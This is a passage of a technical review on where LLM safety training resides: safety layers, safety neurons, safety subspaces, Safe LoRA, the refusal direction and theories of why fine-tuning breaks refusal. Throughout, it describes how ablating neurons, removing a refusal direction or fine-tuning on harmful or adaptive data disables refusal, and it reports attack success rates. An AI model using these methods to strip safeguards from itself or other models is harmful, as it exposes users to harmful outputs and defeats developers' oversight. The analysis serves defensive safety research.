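The second stage is meant to find the region's exact borders by scaling up a band of layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so the replication tried both keyword matching and GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human rater, but neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2 model.

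Changing the dataset of alarming-sounding questions also moved the upper border. Llama-2 had peaks at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and Llama-3 at layers 13, 16 and 28. If the safety layers were a single continuous band, there should be one peak that stays in place. The middle layers seem to be where the model starts to represent harmful requests differently, but these tests give no reason to place the border at layer 12 rather than layer 16.

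### Where different methods place safety

Different search methods also identify different parts of the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared the activity of MLP neurons before and after safety training and ranked them by how much it changed. They ran the less safe model while copying in the safer model's activity for the top-ranked neurons at every step of the reply. Copying the activity of 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total in three models, recovered over 90% of the safety improvement when the less safe model was the instruction-tuned one. Doing the same with random neurons, matched by layer, had no effect.

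| Study | What the search covers | What the score measures | Where safety appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | Change in activity after safety training | MLP neurons |
| Yiran Zhao and colleagues | Attention and MLP neurons | Change in a layer's output after removal | Mostly attention, in the first 10 to 16 layers |
| Shen Li and colleagues | Whole layers | Change in refusals after scaling | Middle layers, such as 6–12 in Llama-3-8B |
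| Yi and colleagues | LoRA weights | Size of entries in a safety update | Repair works best in layers 8–11 |
| Weiwei Qi and colleagues | Single weights | Effect of a typical change on judged safety | Middle-layer value matrices and MLPs, or late experts |

The last row depends on the type of model. In dense models, which use all their weights on every piece of text, Weiwei Qi and colleagues find many of the most important weights in the MLPs and value matrices of the middle layers. (The value matrix determines what information an attention block moves.) In mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, the important weights shift to the experts in late layers. Jungseob Lee and colleagues show that changing the final layer alone can destroy refusal.

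Some of these differences are smaller than they look because the identified layers overlap. Layers 8–11 fall within both the band that Shen Li and colleagues identify for Llama-3-8B and the first 16 layers, which Yiran Zhao and colleagues identify for the same model. The disagreement over attention and MLP blocks is harder to resolve, but it comes at least partly from how the studies were designed. Chen and colleagues searched only MLP neurons, and their safety training adjusted only the MLP blocks, so they could not have found any changes that safety training makes to attention weights. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) searches attention components instead, on the grounds that these route information while MLP blocks retrieve facts.

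Yiran Zhao and colleagues searched both the attention and MLP blocks and found 77% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety neurons in the attention blocks. But the faster version of their search scores query and key neurons by how much the attention pattern changes, and MLP neurons by how much the output vector changes. These scores aren't on a common scale, so the 77% depends partly on the thresholds. The settings that Zongmin Li and colleagues took from the published code keep 1,000 neurons in each query, key and value matrix and 2,000 in each of two MLP matrices, then discard any that don't qualify for every input query.

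*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) acknowledges that reported locations vary between MLP and attention layers but concludes that the studies together establish that safety is highly sparse. This seems too strong. If two studies each identify 1% of a model as safety-critical, but in different places, they agree on the size of the region, which their thresholds largely determine, but not on its location.

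### Whether the searches measure the same thing

Two searches can identify entirely different components and both be correct if they test for different things. Suppose a model refuses only when component A and at least one of components B and C are active, and all three are active after safety training. Removing A stops refusal, but removing only B or only C does not, because the other is still active. A search that removes one component at a time therefore finds only A.

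Suppose that A already detects harmful requests before safety training, and that safety training switches on B and C. Copying B or C from the safe model into the model from before safety training makes it refuse, but copying A changes nothing because A was already active. A search based on recovery therefore finds B and C but not A. The two regions do not overlap, although both results are correct descriptions of the same mechanism.

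Real searches differ in similar ways. SafeNeuron estimates how removal affects a layer's output, and SNIP estimates how it affects the reply. Weiwei Qi and colleagues' ESI score estimates the effect of a typical change, and Chen and colleagues measure recovery. Low overlap between these methods is therefore weaker evidence against a stable region than low overlap between datasets with the same method.

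The choice of test also affects which method looks best. When Weiwei Qi and colleagues added noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SafeNeuron did worst of the named methods. Its ranking raised ASR on HarmBench only to 28.5%, less than half the level reached with the ESI ranking. But SafeNeuron did very well in a removal test. When Yiran Zhao and colleagues set about 0.5% of neurons in the same model to zero, average ASR on their three test sets rose from 19.0% to 82.8%. The studies use different prompts and scorers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this pattern because SafeNeuron's score was designed around removal. ESI was designed around small changes, so the noise test favours it.

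Estimates of how much safety regions overlap between languages also differ. Yiran Zhao and colleagues found that safety neurons for different languages typically overlap by less than 30%, and inferred that safety does not transfer between languages. Poppi and colleagues scored the weights that an attack had changed and found much more overlap, and their attacks in one language broke safety in the others. Both findings could be correct if the neurons that handle harmful queries are mostly separate for each language but the changes that disable refusal are shared.

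### Different regions with similar effects

Regions that contain different weights may still have the same effect on safety. Yiran Zhao and colleagues found safety neurons with one dataset and tested the effect of removing them on three others. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing them raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, while removing the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. Average accuracy on two general tests fell from 36.5% to 34.8% when the safety neurons were removed and to 35.6% when random neurons were removed. The neurons that Chen and colleagues found with one dataset also improved safety on four others. So a region's effect carries over to new harmful prompts better than the exact set of weights it contains.

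Yi and colleagues similarly compared methods by repairing a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, restoring weights that different searches had selected. The share of harmful replies fell from 56.6% to 31.4% with Wanda's selection, 30.1% with SNIP's and 20.4% with their own. A random selection lowered it to 46.1%, a substantial part of the benefit, which suggests that the repair doesn't require a precise target. They also report that the selections from the three searches overlap by more than 60%, but each contains 30% of the adapter's weights, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30%.

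Zongmin Li and colleagues describe their study as "a diagnosis of the consistency" of existing methods, not a rejection of their usefulness in particular settings. They measured which components each search selected but not the effect of removing them, and they leave the relationship between overlap and safety to future work. The obvious next experiment is to delete only the weights common to all ten regions and, separately, an equal number from the parts that vary. If only the first deletion broke refusal, there would be a stable region smaller than the one any single search finds. If both did, safety would depend on more weights than any single search finds.

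Instability in the search for safety-critical weights probably doesn't explain why freezing those weights failed in Wei and colleagues' experiments. For the top 9% of weights by SNIP score, slightly fewer than their smallest freeze covered, the IoU of 0.42 implies that the regions found with two different datasets share at least 76% of their weights on average. The larger freezes would probably have covered most of the remaining weights, but they failed too.

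## Overlap between the weights that serve safety and those that serve general ability

Searches for safety-critical weights also find many weights that a model needs for all text. This is why Wei and colleagues subtract the utility list, and why the overlap among Zongmin Li and colleagues' ten regions fell when they did the same. Some entanglement, meaning that the same weights or directions serve both safety and utility, is to be expected, because only part of what a model does to refuse a harmful request is specific to safety. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for five steps to commit fraud. To decline it properly, the model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and write a suitable reply.

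If refusal depends mostly on weights that also serve general ability, the small safety-only region may matter less than those shared weights in explaining why fine-tuning breaks safety training.

### Overlap in Llama2-chat

Wei and colleagues listed the top 5% of weights by SNIP score on refusals and the top 5% on ordinary answers for each weight matrix of Llama2-7B-chat. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random 5% lists would have an index of about 0.026. The index spiked in certain layers and was lower in MLP matrices than in attention matrices.

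They found the same pattern for directions. Let $U^s$ hold the 100 output directions that carry the most output on refusals, and $U^u$ the 100 that carry the most on ordinary answers. Their similarity is

$$\phi(U^u,U^s)=\frac{\lVert (U^u)^\top U^s\rVert_F^2}{\min(\operatorname{rank}U^u,\ \operatorname{rank}U^s)}$$

which is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. For random sets of 100 directions out of 4,096, it would average about 0.024.

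Wei and colleagues conclude that MLP layers seem to encode more differentiated behaviours. The same may be true for any two kinds of text, but they did not check this by comparing two sets of ordinary answers. SNIP also ignores the sign of a weight's effect, so a shared weight need not help both behaviours.

### Looking for a safety subspace in weight updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for separation in the changes that training makes to a model. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix in the base model and $W_A$ the same matrix in the aligned chat model, the alignment update is

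$$\Delta_A = W_A - W_0$$

A singular value decomposition orders the output directions of $\Delta_A$ from the largest change to the smallest. The top $k$ directions, which form the columns of $U_k$, span the candidate safety subspace. The matrix $P_k = U_kU_k^\top$ projects any later fine-tuning update $\Delta_T$ onto this subspace, so $P_k\Delta_T$ is the part of the update inside it and $(I-P_k)\Delta_T$ is the part outside.

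The energy of an update is the sum of its squared entries, and the share that the projection keeps is

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta_T)=\frac{\lVert P_k\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}$$

If an update has size 3 inside the subspace and 4 outside it, the energy kept is 9/25, or 36%. To compare two updates, Ponkshe and colleagues take just enough top directions from each to cover a chosen share of its energy, then apply the same similarity formula as Wei and colleagues. They call the result mode subspace overlap.

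They studied Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5. Because $\Delta_A$ includes everything a chat model learns after pre-training, they also fine-tuned base models only on safe replies from the BeaverTails dataset and repeated the analysis with that safety-specific update.

### What the four experiments found

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then projected both of the resulting updates onto the top directions of $\Delta_A$, onto a random selection of its directions, and onto directions from a random matrix. The energy each projection kept rose in step with the number of directions and was about the same for all three choices and both kinds of data. So harmful updates are not unusually concentrated in the directions that alignment changed most.

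The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows results when a quarter of the directions remained. It gives accuracy on school mathematics and the average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to replies to AdvBench prompts.

| Model | Accuracy before → after full update | Accuracy, top quarter | Accuracy, random quarter | Harm before → after full update | Harm, top quarter | Harm, random quarter |
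|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

The top directions generally carried more of both the useful and the harmful learning than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any change along the top directions has a large effect, and that these directions have no special connection to safety.

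The symmetry is only rough. In Llama-2 7B, the top quarter accounted for 36% of the rise in harm and the random quarter for 10%, a wider gap than for the gain in accuracy, where the shares were 40% and 30%. The harm scores are also noisy or sensitive to the projection itself. Keeping 99% of the directions should barely change a model, yet in Qwen-2.5 7B it lowered the harm score from 2.12 to between 1.75 and 1.84.

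Next, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful data into the mathematics data and tried to remove the harm by deleting the top alignment directions from the update. Accuracy and harm fell together. Deleting the top directions reduced harm about as much as deleting random ones but lowered accuracy more, so targeting the alignment subspace gave no advantage.

In some models, making the update smaller helped by itself. With half of the update's directions left, Llama-2 7B kept 50–60% of its gain in accuracy but only 26–31% of its rise in harm, whether or not the directions were chosen at random. This effect was not consistent in the Qwen models.

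The third experiment compared the updates directly. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap strongly, because they change safety in opposite directions and the overlap measure ignores sign. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. This might be partly because Ponkshe and colleagues produced both from the same chat model with the same training settings, whereas the alignment update comes from a developer's much longer training.

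That explanation fits less well when the safety-specific update replaces the alignment update, because the strongest overlap was then between the useful and safety-specific updates. However, this result is weak evidence of where the model encodes safety, because the safety tuning worked poorly. The tuned Llama-2 7B scored 3.54 on the harm scale, closer to the base model's 4.27 than to the official chat model's 1.74.

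Finally, they compared the model's activations on mathematics prompts with those on harmful prompts from two datasets, using 5,000 prompts from each. The main directions overlapped more than expected by chance for every pair of datasets, and sometimes a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics set than with the other harmful set. They therefore found no separate subspace for harmful prompts.

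The findings also held in a Llama-3.2 1B model that Ponkshe and colleagues trained for safety with direct preference optimization. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model did not separate safety from learning either. In two Qwen models, the projections left general knowledge scores stable and caused little refusal of harmless requests, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the changes in harm.

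### Why low-energy directions could still matter

Energy measures how large a change is, which can differ from how much it matters for refusal. Suppose a matrix has two output directions, and the model refuses only if the second diagonal entry is positive. The base matrix is zero, and three stages of training make these updates:

$$\Delta_A=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
\Delta_{\text{harmful}}=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad
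\Delta_{\text{useful}}=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

After alignment the second entry is 1, so the model refuses. The harmful update lowers it to 0, so it stops refusing. The first direction holds 99% of the alignment update's energy, 96% of the harmful update's and 100% of the useful update's. If we keep enough directions to cover 95% of each update's energy, all three subspaces consist of the first direction alone, and every pair has an overlap of 1. The overlap measure therefore excludes the second direction, even though that direction completely controls refusal and the useful update doesn't use it.

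The same problem affects the activation experiment. Jungseob Lee and colleagues' probes could separate harmful from harmless prompts even in attacked models. That result is compatible with overlapping main directions, because a probe can use a direction with little energy.

The behavioural experiments are harder to dismiss. In the example, projecting the harmful update onto the first direction would remove all the harm and none of the useful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues saw no such separation, so harm in their models does not lie only at the low-energy end. But they added or removed directions in large blocks, ordered by the energy of one particular update or chosen at random. Even the smallest block, 1% of the directions, contains about 40 in a matrix with 4,096, so a few decisive directions scattered through the list would always be tested together with many others.

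Their evidence therefore counts only against the subspaces they built from these updates, and some other linear subspace might still separate safety from utility. Wei and colleagues broke most refusals without lowering accuracy by removing six directions per matrix, which suggests that a linear subspace can separate the two, at least approximately. They found those directions from example replies, whereas the decomposition of $\Delta_A$ uses no example text.

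Other work also points to partial separation. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) restored safety after harmful fine-tuning with a correction that used only 20 directions, though a small correction can still act through weights that also serve general ability. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the main directions of a safety update with those of the model's original weights. Their similarity was typically below 0.1 when the safety training used LoRA, but generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. The amount of overlap may therefore depend on the safety training method. This comparison also uses only the strongest directions, so it too could miss overlap in weaker ones.

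Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a particular model can have directions that strongly control refusal, including the well-known single refusal direction. They reject the stronger assumption that a stable subspace encodes only safety and survives fine-tuning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) likewise holds that safety is spread over many of the original weight coordinates, but examines whether different coordinates would separate safety from the new task.

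### Safe LoRA and the benefit of a smaller update

Many defences rely on the assumption that Ponkshe and colleagues reject. A well-known one comes from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, who assume that subtracting an unaligned model from an aligned one isolates something related to safety. They call this difference $V$, which is the same as $\Delta_A$ when the unaligned model is the base model. After LoRA fine-tuning, they project the update onto the space that $V$ spans:

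$$\widehat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,\qquad \Delta W \leftarrow \widehat C\,\Delta W$$

They do this only in layers where the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates is below a threshold $\tau$, because they hypothesize that updates that depart from $V$ cause the loss of safety.

If $V$ is square and invertible, the exact projection $\widehat C$ is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster substitute, $C = VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$, which isn't a true projection. It multiplies the update along each direction by that direction's squared singular value in $V$, divided by the norm of $V$. If $V$ has singular values 0.4 and 0.3, its norm is 0.5 and the multipliers are 0.32 and 0.18, so even the component along the favoured direction shrinks by about two-thirds. The substitute can therefore protect safety both by selecting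 directions and by shrinking the whole update.

In the reported results, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 3.0% to 95.8%. Safe LoRA brought the rate back to 3.0% and returned the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, to about its original level. But undoing almost the entire update would have the same result, and harmful data contain little useful learning to preserve.

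Hsu and colleagues' test on mixed data provides more evidence about separability. They fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Ordinary LoRA raised the summary score from 34% to 50.7% and ASR to 45.5%. Safe LoRA, applied to about 11% of the adapted layers, kept the summary score at 49.8% and lowered ASR to 8.8%. It therefore removed most of the harm with little loss in summary quality. Hsu and colleagues did not test whether shrinking the same layers would have worked as well.

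Jungseob Lee and colleagues ran that control on Llama-3.1-8B, using a differently scaled version of the projection. They compared the projection with rescaling each update to the same size without changing its direction. They also tried random subspaces. The table gives refusal rates after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. In the two adaptive attacks, training shapes the update to resist repairs based on its largest directions.

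| Attack | No repair | Projection | Shrinking to the same size | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all matrix types | 0.00 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.48–0.78 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Ordinary, attention only | 0.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.28–0.70 | 0.02–0.22 |
| Adaptive, update spread out | 0.00 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.44–0.78 |
| Adaptive, top directions suppressed | 0.02–0.06 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.94–0.96 |

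Against ordinary attacks, the projection beat shrinking, so the alignment update does contain some information that helps restore refusal. But shrinking alone recovered much of the refusal, and against the adaptive attacks it did just as well. (The random subspaces left more of the update in place, so they aren't matched for size.)

The projection in the table left only 8–17% of the update's norm. With a threshold of 0.5, which leaves more of the update unprojected, refusal after the ordinary attacks was at most 0.04. Jungseob Lee and colleagues measured only refusal in this comparison, not how much useful learning survived such a large reduction.

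*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested that trade-off on harmless data. The results below are for the Safe LoRA settings with the highest task accuracy. "Harmful" is the share of replies to unsafe prompts that Llama-Guard flagged.

| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, Safe LoRA |
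|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

If safety and learning were completely entangled, each gain in safety should reduce task accuracy by a similar amount. If $V$ isolated safety, Safe LoRA should reliably improve safety with almost no loss of task accuracy. Neither prediction fits all four rows. The first row looks like fairly clean separation, but both measures got worse in the last row.

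Newer defences still use the alignment update as a guide. *CSULoRA* (2026) treats the update's dominant directions as practical proxies for alignment, but gradually shrinks the rest of a fine-tuning update instead of discarding it. Such a method may work well even if the proxy is poor, since the shrinking itself can help.

### How harmless training can damage shared weights

Entanglement changes the causal explanation of why fine-tuning breaks refusal. The earlier formula for how one training step changes the refusal loss, with $g_i$ the refusal gradient and $h_i$ the gradient for the new task, splits into two sums:

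$$-\eta\sum_{i\in\text{safety-only}}h_i\,g_i\;-\;\eta\sum_{i\in\text{shared}}h_i\,g_i$$

If the new task doesn't use the safety-only weights, their $h_i$ is zero and the first sum disappears. The second sum can still be large. Suppose a shared weight has $h=-3$ and $g=2$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step raises the weight by 0.03 and the refusal loss by 0.06, so harmless training can weaken refusal without changing any safety-only weights.

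Overlap would explain why protecting only the safety-only region fails, even if fine-tuning creates no new route around it. It also partly answers Springer and colleagues' question of why training on an unrelated task would affect a small safety-critical region. The task depends on some of the same weights, so its update isn't random with respect to safety.

But sharing alone doesn't predict damage. If $h$ were 3 instead of −3, the same step would strengthen refusal. Both outcomes seem to occur in practice. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, ordinary LoRA training on mathematics raised the rate of harmful replies from 9.4% to 11.2% in Llama-3.2-1B but lowered it from 27.0% to 8.5% in Qwen-3-4B. An explanation based on entanglement must therefore also account for why harmless data so often push shared weights towards weaker refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked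 parameters during harmless fine-tuning and found that they drift cumulatively towards directions associated with danger, but this finding doesn't explain why ordinary examples cause the drift.

The explanation must also account for why safety declines much more than utility. When Guo and colleagues trained models on 100 harmless examples, performance on science questions and on news material that the models had learned fell much less than ASR rose. Safety and utility can share weights and still decline unequally, because refusal can flip at a threshold. If a model refuses whenever some internal score exceeds 1, a fall from 1.1 to 0.9 ends refusal, while an equally small change may barely affect its answers to science questions.

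Changes to the shared weights can't fully explain why fine-tuning breaks safety training, at least for the shared weights that Wei and colleagues' scores identify. Their 3% figure excludes those weights, but they froze many of them in their freezing test, and refusal still collapsed after fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples.

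## Low-rank safety and why a small target need not be a fragile one

Freezing individual weights is a poor test of the claim that safety depends on a few directions, because a direction can involve every weight in a matrix. Wei and colleagues froze at most 67% of the weights, which would leave a third of the squared length of an evenly spread direction free to change. The failure of their freeze therefore does not rule out low-rank safety. But having few sensitive directions does not by itself make a model fragile, because fine-tuning must also move the model along them.

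### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence for low-rank safety comes from models' activations, the vectors they compute internally. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages gave a candidate direction for each layer and each of several positions at the end of the prompt, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best. Removing the part of the activations along that direction at every layer made the models answer most harmful requests, while adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones, including one about the health benefits of yoga.

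General ability barely changed. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU with the direction removed and 79.9 with it intact. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test that covers misinformation and stereotypes, fell slightly in every model. The effect on refusal varied more. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in one test without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt. Something besides this direction apparently protects that model. Arditi and colleagues present their work as an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

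The refusal direction is a direction in the model's activations, not a set of weights. The model computes its activations anew for each prompt, and every matrix that adds to the running vector can contribute to the component along that direction. Arditi and colleagues show that removing the direction is equivalent to a rank-one change in each of these matrices. In Llama-2-7B, they hold about 2.1 billion weights, nearly a third of the model. The component can also shrink while the weights stay the same. In Qwen 1.8B, a suffix optimized to break refusal reduced it almost to its level on harmless prompts.

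Later work found more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones with up to five dimensions in every model it tested, and every direction in these cones controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Five dimensions out of several thousand is still very few, so refusal is better described as low-rank than as a single direction.

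Arditi and colleagues changed their models deliberately and did no fine-tuning. Their results show that a small, well-chosen change can disable refusal, but not that ordinary training tends to make such a change.

### What a random update costs

To work out how often an update would damage safety by chance, we need a formula for the damage. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in a model's $n$ weights, and measure the loss of safety as the fall in the average log-probability of safe replies. For small changes, Springer and colleagues use

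$$\text{loss}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much the model's output distribution changes when the weights move slightly in a given direction. Each eigenvalue of $F$ is the sensitivity along the corresponding eigenvector. Safety is low-rank in this sense if a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero.

The formula assumes that the safety-trained model already gives the ideal distribution of safe replies. No change can then improve its safety, so the slope of the loss starts at zero and the damage comes from the curvature. Real models fall short of this ideal, and if the slope isn't zero, a first-order term appears, as in the earlier formulas with a refusal gradient, and dominates for small steps. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it also requires a zero slope, because otherwise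 a small step in the right direction would improve safety and violate their inequality. The formula therefore can't describe cases such as Qwen-3-4B, which became safer when Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained it on mathematics.

Now suppose that the update has length $\eta$ and points in a random direction. On average, its squared length divides equally among the $n$ directions, so each eigenvector gets $\eta^2/n$. Adding up the costs gives

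$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\frac{\eta^2}{n}=\frac{\eta^2\,\operatorname{Tr}(F)}{2n}$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues and the trace $\operatorname{Tr}(F)$ is their sum. The average damage depends on the total sensitivity and not on how concentrated it is. A model with four weights shows this:

| $F$ | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
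| $\operatorname{diag}(1,1,1,1)$ | $0.5\,\eta^2$ | $0.5\,\eta^2$ | $0.5\,\eta^2$ |
| $\operatorname{diag}(4,0,0,0)$ | $0.5\,\eta^2$ | $0$ | $2\,\eta^2$ |
| $\operatorname{diag}(1,0,0,0)$ | $0.125\,\eta^2$ | $0$ | $0.5\,\eta^2$ |

The first two models have the same total sensitivity and the same average loss, but the damage varies more in the second, where sensitivity is concentrated. In the first, every update of a given length does the same damage. In the second, about 61% of random updates do less damage than average, and about 18% do more than twice the average.

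In the third row, each sensitive direction is as sensitive as in the first row, but there is one such direction instead of four, which cuts the average damage to a quarter. So a smaller safety region is either equally fragile or less fragile under random updates, depending on what we hold constant.

A random update to a real model would almost entirely miss a small subspace. With seven billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, about one part in 70 million of the update's squared length would fall on those directions. Springer and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' 3% of weights as evidence for such a subspace, but 3% of seven billion weights is 210 million coordinates, so that region is sparse but not low-dimensional.

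Concentration matters a great deal if fine-tuning tends to move the weights along the sensitive directions. If all the sensitivity lies equally in 100 of seven billion directions, an update along one of them does 70 million times as much damage as the average random update of the same length. Anyone who argues that safety is fragile because it depends on few directions therefore has to explain why fine-tuning would move the weights along them. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), which uses the same quadratic formula to choose training data, makes a similar point with a two-dimensional example, where the trade-off between learning a task and limiting drift depends on how much the task's gradient overlaps the sensitive directions.

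### Two ways to steer fine-tuning

The simplest possibility is that the fine-tuning gradient points partly into the sensitive directions from the start, which Springer and colleagues call the first-order regime. The model then moves into the sensitive subspace in proportion to training time $t$, and because the loss is quadratic in that movement, the damage grows as $t^2$. This is the obvious explanation for the damage done by harmful data, which trains the model directly to comply.

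It may also apply to harmless data. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) found that training Llama-2 on Alpaca also lowered its loss on harmful answers, which means those answers became more likely. *NeuronGuard* (2026) found that the gradients of a user's task and a safety objective opposed each other in a large fraction of training steps. That result alone is weak evidence, because unrelated gradients would oppose each other about half the time, usually very slightly.

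Springer and colleagues focus more on the case where the first gradient misses the sensitive directions. They argue that the path of training can still bend into those directions under three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Below, $g$ is the fine-tuning gradient at the start, $\nabla g$ is the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move, and $P$ is the projection onto the sensitive subspace.

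1. Low-rank sensitivity: $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so $\lVert Pg\rVert\le\varepsilon$.
3. Curvature coupling: $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\rVert\ge\gamma$. As training follows the gradient, the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace at a rate of at least $\gamma$, weighted by sensitivity.

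If training moves continuously downhill from the starting weights $\theta^*$, its path for small $t$ is

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g+O(t^3)$$

The first term is the initial velocity multiplied by time, and the second is the effect of acceleration, as in the formula for a falling object. The second condition means that the velocity contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, but the third condition means that the acceleration does contribute.

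For example, suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, both zero at the start. Refusal depends only on $y$, with a safety loss of $y^2$, and the new task has the loss

$$L=-x+2xy$$

At first, raising $x$ lowers the task loss and changing $y$ has no effect, so the gradient has no component in the safety direction. Once training has raised $x$ to 0.1, the second term becomes $0.2y$, and lowering $y$ also lowers the task loss. For small $t$, $x$ grows roughly as $t$ and $y$ falls roughly as $-t^2$, so the safety loss is about $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

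Springer and colleagues' two main theorems generalise the two parts of this calculation. The first concerns the cost of moving into the sensitive subspace. If the model moves a distance $\delta$ into it, the safety loss is at least of the order of $\lambda\delta^2$, provided the whole update is small enough. The second concerns how quickly training takes the model there:

$$\bigl\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\bigr\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\varepsilon t-O(t^3)$$

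The sensitivity-weighted movement is at least $\gamma t^2/2$, minus whatever the small initial component and higher-order terms could cancel. Substituting this into the quadratic loss gives damage of about $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Springer and colleagues call this a quartic scaling law and use it to explain why safety seems to fail suddenly.

### How much the theorems establish

The proof of the quartic law has a gap. The first theorem leaves an error term of the order of the update's length cubed. Since the model also moves along the task's own directions at a rate proportional to $t$, this error can be of order $t^3$, and the combined bound is roughly

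$$\frac{\gamma^2}{8}t^4-Ct^3$$

for some constant $C$. At small $t$, where the approximation is supposed to hold, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the bound can be negative and guarantee nothing. If $\gamma^2/8$ and $C$ both equal 1, for instance, the bound at $t=0.1$ is $-0.0009$. Quartic growth does occur in the two-weight example, because its safety loss has no cubic term, so the mechanism is possible. To prove the law in general, Springer and colleagues would need a tighter limit on the error.

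A more basic problem is that the third condition assumes much of what the theory is meant to explain. In the example, $y$ moves because the task loss contains the term $2xy$. With a loss of $-x+x^2$, the curvature would be just as strong but $y$ would stay at zero. Curvature coupling therefore requires the new task to depend on the safety-sensitive directions, a form of entanglement not visible in the first gradient. High dimensionality doesn't make this dependence more likely, because an acceleration in a random direction would miss a small subspace just as the first gradient does. We still need to know why mathematics problems or everyday instructions would couple to refusal.

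Springer and colleagues say that degradation is "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but they also describe fragility more broadly as an intrinsic property of fine-tuning. Only the conditional claim could follow from the theorems. A task with weak coupling or a defence that blocks the sensitive directions at every step could leave safety almost unchanged. In the two-weight example, holding $y$ at zero throughout training prevents all the damage, however strongly the loss curves.

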